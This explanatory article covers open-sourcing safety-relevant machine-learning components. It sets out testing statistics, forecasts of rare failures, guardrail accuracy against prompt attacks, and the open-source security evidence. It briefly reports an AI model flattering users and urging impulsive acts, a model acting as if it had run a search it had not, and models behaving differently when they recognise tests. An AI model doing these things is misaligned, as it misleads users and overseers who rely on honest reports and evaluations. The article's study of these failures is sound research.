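# Releasing safety-relevant machine-learning components as open source: what outside users find that internal testing misses

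## What the components are and what a release changes

An AI product such as a chatbot or a video feed is a trained model with software around it. Different parts of that software train the model, filter its inputs and outputs, rank what the user sees, and measure how the product behaves. A safety-relevant component, or module, is a separable part of this kind whose failure can cause or hide harm.

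Developers keep many of these components private. They sometimes publish one, partly in the hope that outside users will run it in ways the developers never tried and find faults that internal tests missed. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a lot on what the component does and how much of it those users receive.

### Control, optimisation and test components

A control component determines what a system accepts, shows or does while it runs. The most common example is a safety classifier, a model that reads a message and labels it as allowed or not. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces a classifier that anyone can download, suggests that a video-game forum might use one to catch posts about cheating. A classifier can fail by letting harmful material through or by blocking people who have a good reason to ask.

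An optimisation component sets what training pushes a model towards, or what a system ranks highest. Examples include training code, ranking formulas and loss functions, which score how wrong a model's output is so that training can reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated GPT-4o validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Training builds a fault of this kind into the model, so every product that uses the model inherits it. A simple coding mistake in training code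 can spread the same way.

A test component measures a model's behaviour. It may be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), an evaluation harness (the software that runs the model on the tasks and calculates its score) or an auditing tool. If a benchmark's answer key contains errors, every model still gets a score, but the wrong models can pass. A faulty test does harm indirectly, when somebody relies on the score to launch a model.

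In all of these components, the problems worth finding are failure modes, which are repeatable ways the component goes wrong. For example, a chatbot that endorses whatever medical theory its user proposes has a failure mode, while a single rude reply is just a bad output.

### How a developer tests before release

Internal testing includes every check the developer runs or commissions before release. Companies differ in the details, but they usually start with small, artificial tests and move on to large, realistic ones.

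A unit test runs a small piece of code on a known input and compares the result with what the programmer expects. For neural networks, *torchtest2* (2026) describes a library that needs only a model and one batch of data, so it can be used before a training pipeline exists. It checks whether gradients and parameter updates behave as they should in a healthy model, whether samples in the same batch affect one another, and whether the input influences the output at all. Such a test covers only the properties its author thought to include.

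Next is held-out evaluation, in which the developer scores the trained model on data kept out of training. OpenAI's version covers mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. The inputs are fixed in advance, so the scores don't cover anything left out of them. In April 2025 OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and the behavioural scores generally looked good.

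Red-teamers deliberately try to make the system misbehave, but they only sample the attacks they can think of in the time they have. OpenAI's launch-blocking safety evaluations at that point dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, not with risks to users such as a lonely person who enjoys being agreed with. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model, and some of them reported that the new GPT-4o "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because the numbers were positive.

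Those numbers came partly from the last step, a limited rollout. OpenAI runs A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new model and compare ratings and usage patterns. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deploys to small "canary" groups. This is the only step that samples the real use distribution, the mix of inputs, settings and purposes in a component's actual use. But the sample is small, and the developer sees it through metrics it chose beforehand. Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic model, but OpenAI finished the full rollout on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong.

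Faults can also get past all of these steps because their trigger is rare. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change the company made to its programming assistant in March 2026. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. A bug made it do so on every later turn as well, so the assistant kept losing the reasons for its actions. The change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug occurred only in sessions resumed after such a gap, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce.

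Ordinary software offers some evidence of how typical this is. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues, 2017) examined 119 bug reports from users of three families of open-source applications (Eclipse plug-ins, OpenOffice and the content manager Nuxeo). The researchers judged 70% of the faults extremely hard or impossible to find in-house, because testers could not recreate the conditions, nobody knew that the conditions mattered, or there were too many combinations to try. Of these hard faults, 78% appeared only in combination with something in the user's own environment, such as a plug-in, a file or a network connection. The researchers classified the faults by their own reading of each report, and the 70% is not an estimate for safety classifiers. The reasons the faults were hard to find apply quite well to such classifiers, though, since a model that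 accepts free text has far more possible inputs than a word processor has settings.

### Degrees of access

An outside user is anyone who runs or studies the component without working for its developer or under the developer's direction. A hobbyist who downloads a model is therefore an outside user, while red-teaming by a contractor who follows the company's brief counts as internal testing.

What outside users can find out depends on how much of the system they can access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a generative AI system: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. (An API lets a programmer send requests to the system from code.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale with seven levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses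 "black-box" for access that only lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs, and "white-box" for access to the model's weights, which lets the auditor inspect its internal workings and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers how the developer built and deployed the system, including source code, training data and internal test results.

Labels such as "white-box" are a bit unreliable because papers define them differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on what evidence an AI audit needs, counts source code as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as "outside-the-box" access. It is safer to name what the outsider receives.

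| What the outsider receives | What becomes possible | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A finished product | Noticing odd behaviour in ordinary use | Telling which part of the system caused it |
| A hosted service, called from code | Sending thousands of chosen inputs and counting the results | Looking inside, or stopping the developer from changing the version |
| Weights | Running the model privately, examining its internal activity, retraining it | How the developer trained it, and on what |
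| Code | Reading the logic, correcting it, proposing the correction | Rebuilding a trained model without its data |
| Training data and tests | Tracing a fault to its origin, and seeing what the developer's own checks left out | The developer's live deployment and its users |

For a trained model, each row roughly includes the ones before it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes the general point that, resources aside, stronger access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Other components skip rows. An evaluation harness, for example, usually has no weights, so publishing its code and test items releases the whole component.

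The step from the second row to the third matters most for control components. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with black-box access cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. If a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter on its input or output.

People who receive a component may still be unable to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on practical matters such as computing resources and technical skill. A researcher who has a large model's weights but no machine big enough to run it is, for most purposes, still on the second row.

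### Why open weights are not open source

Strictly, open source means code published under a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and share it, though people often use the term for any model they can download. Open weights means that anyone can download a model's learned parameters, the numbers that training produced, with or without its training code and data. Nobody can see why a model rejects an input by reading a few billion parameters, the way a programmer can by reading source code.

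The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, has written a separate definition for AI. It includes the usual freedoms to use, study, modify and share. For machine learning, it also requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. These requirements also apply to single components, so publishing the weights alone does not meet them. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. A permissive licence does not settle whether a model is open source. OpenAI's downloadable classifier has one, but the company still calls it open-weight. *A Different Approach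 to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety, uses "open" for every degree of openness.

The distinction matters in practice when someone has to fix a buggy AI system. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, they need the software that prepared the data, the software that trained the system, the resulting parameters and all the training data that the developer can legally share. Suppose that a safety classifier keeps flagging harmless posts in some dialect. Someone who has only the weights can retrain the classifier on better examples to stop the false flags, but they cannot tell whether the cause was careless labelling, a filtering script that removed the dialect, or the loss function.

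The Initiative lets developers withhold data that they cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, if they describe it in detail. It argues that practitioners do not necessarily work from the raw data when they modify a trained model. This argument seems fair for modification but is less convincing for diagnosis, and the Initiative itself accepts that training data is important for studying a model.

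### Exposure and inspection

Publishing a component exposes it to a wider range of uses and opens it to inspection, and it is easy to credit one of these changes with the results of the other. Outsiders use the component in languages the developer does not speak, on unusual hardware, and for purposes nobody at the company had in mind. They can also take it apart, find the cause of a fault and repair it.

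Outsiders can examine a closed product only by using it, but everyday use alone can reveal many problems. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) presents case studies in which ordinary users spotted harmful behaviour that conventional audits have trouble detecting, because auditors lacked the users' knowledge of their own situations. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) lists search engines, rating sites and machine translation among the systems where users raised problems that expert auditors had missed. Case studies cannot show how often users find such problems or how many they miss.

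Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in a system that outsiders could use but not inspect. In August 2025 the company's servers began to send some requests to the wrong machines, at first about 0.8% of requests to one model and 16% in the worst hour. Two more bugs appeared later that month. The company's evaluations missed the decline in quality, in part because the model often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Users noticed the decline, and their reports helped the engineers isolate the causes, but users could only describe symptoms. One cause was a fault in a compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) that gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, which a customer could not have discovered by chatting with the model. The engineers also had limited evidence, because privacy rules restricted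 which conversations they could read. An outsider who runs a published component on their own machine can examine both the failing input and the code.

That outsider can write a flaw report, which describes a failure mode in enough detail for the maintainer to reproduce it. The maintainer is the person or body that accepts changes to a published component and issues new versions. An outsider who can fully inspect the component can also include a correction in the report.

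Developers who release a component give up control over whether its users install fixes. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the rollback reached all GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT in about 24 hours. The developer of a published component can issue a new version, but other people decide whether to install it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt updates, and that systems built on those models inherit their flaws in the meantime. Fix uptake measures this as the share of running copies that have installed a given correction.

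Publication also doesn't guarantee much exposure. A chatbot with millions of customers may well get more varied use in a day than a rarely downloaded classifier gets in a year.

### Crashes and silent failures

How much a component gains from either depends on how it fails. When a program crashes, users can see that something is wrong without knowing how it works. A silent failure produces plausible results and no error message. Gazzola and colleagues give the example of a flight simulator that gets the flight conditions slightly wrong, which only someone who already knows how the system should behave would notice.

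Safety-relevant components are prone to silent failures. A classifier that misses a dangerous message passes it along just as it would a harmless one. A training run with an incorrect loss function still produces a model, and a benchmark with a faulty answer key still produces a score.

Silent failures are also common in the underlying software. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 296 high-priority bug reports for PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for building neural networks. In 19.2% of the reports, the compiler produced wrong output without a crash or warning, while 19.57% involved compiler crashes. One silent bug kept a large language model, OLMo, from training properly. Five leading automated testing tools together caught only 33.8% of the silent bugs in the researchers' benchmark. The true share of silent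 faults is probably higher than 19.2%, because people can report only the wrong outputs they notice.

To notice a silent error, a person or a program needs an independent way to judge what is right. TrainCheck, a tool that *torchtest2* discusses, derives its standard from records of training runs known to be good, and it detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within a single training step. Outside users can judge from their own knowledge of a native language or a trade, or by comparison with a second implementation. With a closed product, they can do little with that knowledge except complain. In both of its incidents, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and it took weeks to fix everything.

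## Estimating what internal tests could have missed

A developer about to publish a component usually has a long list of passed tests but no direct measure of what those tests missed. A rough estimate takes only a few minutes and is worth making before deciding whether to release, because it shows how many failures could be happening in daily use and how few of them anyone might report.

### What a clean test run rules out

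Let p be the failure rate, the chance that a single use of the component goes wrong. If the tests are independent of one another and resemble real use, each passes with probability 1 − p, and all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a clean run rules out any failure rate that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

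(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003. If people use the component 5 million times a day, that bound allows up to 1,500 failures a day, though the true number may well be zero.

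| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at 5 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 75,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 15 |
| 15,000,000 | 0.00002% | 1 |

The first row is not far-fetched, since Twitter ran 200 trials per comparison when it checked its photo-cropping software for bias.

Testers can easily overstate n. If a tester writes 100 prompts and has a model paraphrase each one 100 times, the 10,000 results may contain little more information than the original 100, which would put the bound closer to 3% than to 0.03%. The bound also depends on recognising failures when they occur, and a grader that catches only half of the bad outputs doubles it to 6/n. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. Repairing the fault and rerunning the same tests does not bring it back to 3/n, because the developer has now fitted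 the component to those tests.

### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long ago in software that people's lives depend on, such as flight controls. A common target for such software is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software or 340 years for a thousand copies. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing therefore cannot establish such rates in any practical amount of time.

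Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, partly by asking what a tester should expect after a run of clean tests. Suppose the tester knows nothing about the failure rate at the start and treats every value as equally likely. After n clean tests, the chance that the next n uses are also clean is only about one half. The component with 5 million uses a day reaches 10,000 uses in less than three minutes.

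Time is less of an obstacle for many AI components, since a classifier can process millions of inputs in parallel. Testers are more likely to run out of realistic inputs with labels they can trust. They need 15 million such inputs to lower the bound to one failure a day.

### When the tests do not resemble use

The 3/n bound applies to the mix of inputs in the tests. To see what happens when real use has a different mix, divide the inputs into groups, for example by language. The overall failure rate is then a weighted sum:

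p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here each w is a group's share of real use, and each p is the failure rate within that group.

Suppose that 2% of use is in a language the developer never tested, and that the component fails 10% of the time in it. This use adds 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 to the failure rate, or 10,000 failures a day. The other 98% of use adds at most 0.98 × 0.0003, or about 1,470 failures a day. The total could be more than seven times the 1,500 that the developer believed was the maximum. Another million clean tests in the languages already covered would hardly change the total.

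The developer could easily have found the fault by drawing the 10,000 tests at random from real use. About 200 of them would have been in the missing language, and about 20 would have failed. A developer who has no such sample can at least list the groups and test each one separately. If 300 tests in a group all pass, the upper bound on that group's failure rate is 1%. If a group has no tests, the tests alone cannot exclude a failure rate of 100% for it.

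Classifiers for malicious prompts give some idea of how large these differences can be. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security vendor Zenity, collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, some harmless and some containing attacks. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they read these prompts, and scored the classifiers in two ways. The first was ordinary cross-validation, where the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. For the second, stricter test, Fomin left one whole dataset out of training, tested on it, and repeated this for each dataset.

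The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. For the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, so the share of malicious-harmless pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

Results varied widely around the average. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of a set of ordinary business emails when it had trained on similar ones, and 17.4% when it had not. The two figures for each dataset come from somewhat different samples. One plausible reason for the drop is that the classifiers learn what each dataset looks like. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was enough to label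 an example correctly. But removing the suspect features barely changed the score, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the drop.

These classifiers were built for the study, and a finished guardrail (a filter that a developer places around a model) might hold up better. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three downloadable guardrails on 13 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. With each dataset weighted equally, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was right 69% of the time, Qwen3Guard 68% and Granite Guardian 58%. The guardrails missed between 46% and 59% of the inputs they should have flagged. The paper has no matching figures for data like the guardrails' own training data, so the results don't show how much of the error comes from unfamiliar inputs and how much from the difficulty of the task.

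Equal weights also don't match most real traffic. In the same tests, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 6% of harmless inputs. If 99% of a product's traffic were harmless and the same error rates applied, the guardrail would classify about 94% of inputs correctly but still miss about half of the attacks. So for a control component, it makes sense to do the estimate separately for misses and false alarms.

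### Settings and shared blind spots

Users of a published component also choose its settings, such as the model it works with, the numerical precision and the thresholds. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Testers can cover every pair of values with a few well-chosen runs (fewer than a dozen for twenty on/off settings), but they can still miss a fault that occurs only when three settings have particular values.

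In practice, developers often test far less than that. In *The Foundation Cracks*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 230 bug fixes from 2024 in Transformers, a widely used open-source library for running and training language models. They found that the library's tests had caught only 14 of the bugs (6.1%) when programmers introduced them. That figure excludes bugs that programmers noticed and removed before submitting their code, so it is not the share of all bugs that the tests catch.

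The researchers then ran the tests against 139 of these bugs to find out why the tests had missed them. In 32.4% of cases, no test called the faulty function. In another 41.7%, tests called it but not under the conditions that triggered the bug. Interfaces with dozens of parameters often had tests for only one combination. For one image-and-text model, the tests ran only with a caching option off, so they missed a bug that appeared when it was on.

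In the remaining 25.9%, the tests ran every faulty line and still passed. For example, a function that resizes a model's vocabulary had replaced a special layer, which rescaled its values, with an ordinary one. The test checked the new layer's shape, which was correct, but not its type.

Mistakes of this sort are hard for the original programmers to find, because they often write the tests too and carry the same assumptions into both. A developer who never thought about right-to-left scripts will leave them out of the code and the tests. Comparing the code's output with another library's helps only if the other library is correct. Jiang and colleagues point out that vLLM, a library for running models quickly, often checks its output against that of Transformers, so an error in Transformers could pass the tests of both. The rule of three does not protect against such mistakes, because a test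 that repeats the programmer's mistake passes every time, however large n becomes.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Lowering the bound takes so many tests that researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. A pass does not show how close the model came to failing. If a prompt draws a harmful answer in one attempt out of 100, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a pass.

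In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, had a model write prompts asking about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For a small sample of these prompts, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. They then used these measurements to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger sample.

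The forecast relies on a pattern among the riskiest prompts. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by roughly the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the riskiest of 1,000 has 0.001. The negative logarithms are 9.2 and 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, they will be 5.2 for 10,000 prompts and 3.9 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then elicit a harmful answer about 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the riskiest of 1,000. The researchers fit a line to only the ten highest values in the sample, so the forecast is sensitive to which prompts happen to be sampled.

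When the team forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts of the riskiest prompt were that close, and 34% were too low. These forecasts are coarse, but 900 tests without a failure would have given only an upper bound on the failure rate. The method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution, so it doesn't address the missing language in the earlier example. In most experiments, the team also measured the probability of one specific sentence rather than of any harmful answer, because that took less computation.

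OpenAI researchers addressed realism more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then did the same in real traffic after release so the team could check its forecasts. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series.

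Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the types of disallowed content where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model worked about as well overall, because many rates hardly changed.

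The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

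Simulation has another advantage over artificial tests because models often recognise such tests and may behave differently in them. When the team asked a model to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

A developer publishing a new component may have no past traffic to replay, but public data can partly substitute for it. Forecasts made with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made with recent private data. This result is for chatbots, and Williams and colleagues caution that agents that use many tools would need a separate check.

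Any method that samples ordinary use still has trouble detecting the rarest failures. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Faults that nobody has thought of are harder still to find, because someone has to recognise them as a pattern. For these, the OpenAI team assumed that its audit would catch any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten such types. With about 700,000 sampled replies, the lowest rate it could rule out was 0.00286%, nearly seven times the rate that the rule of three gives for one known type.

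Several newer methods search where failures are more common and then correct their estimates for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses one called importance sampling. It proposes making an unsafe version of a model, which produces harmful answers more often, and weighting each answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of more likely steps. They sample prompts at random, keep those with the worst results, generate variations of them and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand.

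Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced extremely long or repetitive answers. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they state that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Such a method is better for comparing two versions of a component than for predicting daily failures. Realistic examples of a rare behaviour are also still hard to collect. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of collecting them, no earlier training method beat the baseline of sampling until enough real examples appear and then training a model on them.

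### From failures to reports

Widespread use will expose failures that testing missed. If the failure rate is p, the chance that N uses include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a rate of one in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including a failure, while a day with 5 million uses has a 99.3% chance.

The developer learns of a failure only if somebody notices it and reports it, so the number to estimate is

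expected reports = N × p × share noticed × share reported

The 10,000 clean tests could not rule out 1,500 failures a day. If users noticed 1% of those failures and reported 1% of the ones they noticed, the developer could expect one report for every 10,000 failures. That is 0.15 reports a day, or about one a week. If reports arrived independently, about one week in three would have none. Both percentages are illustrative, and a developer should try a range of values.

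The result depends heavily on how much people use the component. With 50,000 uses a day and the same rates, the expected wait for one report is almost two years. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a little-used component works. But if several groups search it separately, the overlap between the faults they find can help estimate how many faults remain.

The share of failures that users notice also varies by type of failure. If native speakers notice half of the 10,000 daily failures in the untested language and still report only 1% of those, the developer will get about 50 reports a day. For a safety classifier, false alarms will probably produce more reports than misses, because users know something went wrong when their harmless message disappears but have little reason to tell the developer when their harmful message gets through.

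## Deciding on release: will outsiders find the faults?

Publishing a component lets outsiders deliberately look for faults, including misses that ordinary users seldom report. Programmers have argued since the 1990s about whether enough people will do this, and the evidence from ordinary software is a reasonable place to start.

### The argument from many readers

Eric Raymond, a programmer who studied how volunteers built the Linux operating system, summed up the argument as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), Raymond gives a longer version, claiming that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly characterise almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone.

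Raymond's main reason is that each new user stresses the program in a different way and brings different tools to the search, so a bug that defeats one person may be easy for another. The searchers hardly need to coordinate with each other, only with the developer who collects the fixes. They also select themselves, since someone who has used the software, learned how it works and written a plausible fix probably has something useful to offer. Torvalds objected to Raymond's first wording because the person who finds a problem usually isn't the one who understands it. He thought finding the problem was harder than understanding it.

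A simple model shows what the argument needs. Suppose that each reader has a chance q of finding and reporting a given fault, and that k readers search independently. The chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 5%, two readers have about a 10% chance of finding a given fault, and fifty readers have a 92% chance. But k counts only the people who look, and they can be far fewer than the people who could. Faults also differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose q is 10% for half the faults and zero for the other half, which no outsider can see or recognise. The average is still 5%, but fifty readers will find only about half the faults, and another thousand readers will find almost nothing more.

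The argument assumes that competent outsiders look at the component, that the published material lets them see the fault, that they recognise it as a fault, that they report it, and that the maintainer acts. If each of these five assumptions held for 80% of the faults that met the previous ones, only about a third of all faults would be corrected.

Raymond's evidence was that Linux ran for months at a time. He argued that if many bugs were deep, a system that complex, with that many contributors, should have collapsed at some point. This is fair evidence about crashes but not about security holes, because a program can run smoothly for years with a hole in it.

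### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open source library that encrypts web traffic. In 2012 its maintainers released a version with a feature that let one computer check whether another was still connected. The first computer sent a short message and stated its length, and the second sent the message back. The code never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys.

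This fault, Heartbleed, lasted two years, until researchers at Google and at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently in 2014. It should have been an easy case for Linus's Law, because anyone could read the code, the mistake was a missing comparison, and a large share of the world's secure web servers ran the software.

Jim Zemlin, who led the Linux Foundation, said of the serious flaws that came to light in that period that "the eyeballs weren't really looking", according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*. OpenSSL had an enormous number of users but only a few regular developers. Users had no reason to read the code as long as their encryption worked, and Heartbleed did not disrupt normal use.

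After Heartbleed, the foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support neglected projects that much of the internet relied on. By the end of 2016, developers were making three times as many changes to OpenSSL each month, and they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker can exploit). The extra effort uncovered faults that were already there, so a short list of known faults in a published component is not very reassuring unless someone can say who searched for them.

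### Do more contributors mean fewer vulnerabilities?

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, tested Linus's Law on the kernel (the core) of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They used the change log to count the developers who had worked on each file, then compared the counts with known vulnerabilities. A file that at least nine developers had changed was 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as a file with fewer contributors.

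*Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (Meneely, 2011) describes the design using slightly later data. Over 16 months, 557 developers changed 10,454 kernel files, and 284 of these (about 3%) later needed a security patch. Meneely and Williams repeated the analysis in 2010 with two more open source projects, the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times more likely to have a vulnerability.

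These results are weaker evidence against Raymond than they look, because they concern people who edited the files and who, unlike those who only read them, could add vulnerabilities. Meneely acknowledges that Linus's Law also covers users and testers, whom these studies leave out. Important, complicated files also probably attract more developers and contain more mistakes regardless of how many people edit them. A file counts as vulnerable only if somebody has found a vulnerability in it, so a file that gets more scrutiny can look worse than a neglected one.

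Favato, Ishitani and colleagues, in *Linus's Law*, found a similar correlation between developers and programming flaws in a pilot study of seven popular Java projects, and the same doubts apply to their result.

Meneely and colleagues (2014) came closer to counting readers in a later study of 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size, possibly because programmers ask for more reviewers when a change looks risky. However, files were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that developers should care more about who reads a component than about how many people do.

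In another study of Chromium, Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan (2015) compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities and found that the files with the most ordinary bugs per line were not the files with the most vulnerabilities per line. So a maintainer who gets many routine bug reports can't assume that anyone is looking for the dangerous faults.

### Does published code get safer with age?

If people keep finding and fixing faults, old code should have fewer left to find over time. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this decline in the vulnerability records of four operating systems and could not rule out that people kept finding vulnerabilities at a constant rate.

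Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), thought better data might give a different answer. They chose OpenBSD, an open source operating system whose developers put security first, and traced each vulnerability back through the source code to the version that introduced it. They counted 140 vulnerabilities over seven and a half years and fifteen versions, and 87 of them (62%) were already in the first version they studied. Unchanged code from that version made up 61% of the last version, so the old code was not obviously worse than the new.

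Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about 68% of them by the end, after more than seven years of public scrutiny. They had no measure of how hard people were searching, so some of the decline in reports could reflect a loss of interest.

The process was also slow, with half of the original vulnerabilities that people found taking at least 2.6 years to come to light. *Is open source security a myth* treats this figure as apparent evidence against Raymond and cites a sceptic who asked whether anyone was reading the available source code. The figure does count against Raymond's claim that somebody will characterise almost every problem quickly. But a developer deciding on a release needs only the weaker claim that outsiders will find some important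 faults earlier than the developer would alone. The OpenBSD study cannot test this claim because it has no closed version of OpenBSD for comparison.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs had fewer known vulnerabilities per line as time passed, although new code was not reliably safer than old code. Half of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities lasted longer than 477 days, compared with 308 days in Firefox. (The 477 days are not comparable with the earlier 2.6 years, because the two teams dated the origin of a vulnerability differently.)

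Shi and colleagues suggest that Firefox does better because of its larger developer community, test releases and mature bug-tracking system. But they also found nearly ten times as many vulnerabilities per line in Firefox, and operating-system faults may be harder to detect. Even in these two well-known projects, a typical vulnerability lasted most of a year or longer, so a developer who publishes a less popular component should probably not expect outsiders to remove its faults within a few months.

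### What carries over to machine learning

Training scripts, ranking formulas and evaluation harnesses are ordinary code, so the software evidence applies to them fairly directly. The delays seen in other software also occur here. A fault in how open training code accumulated gradients lasted about three years.

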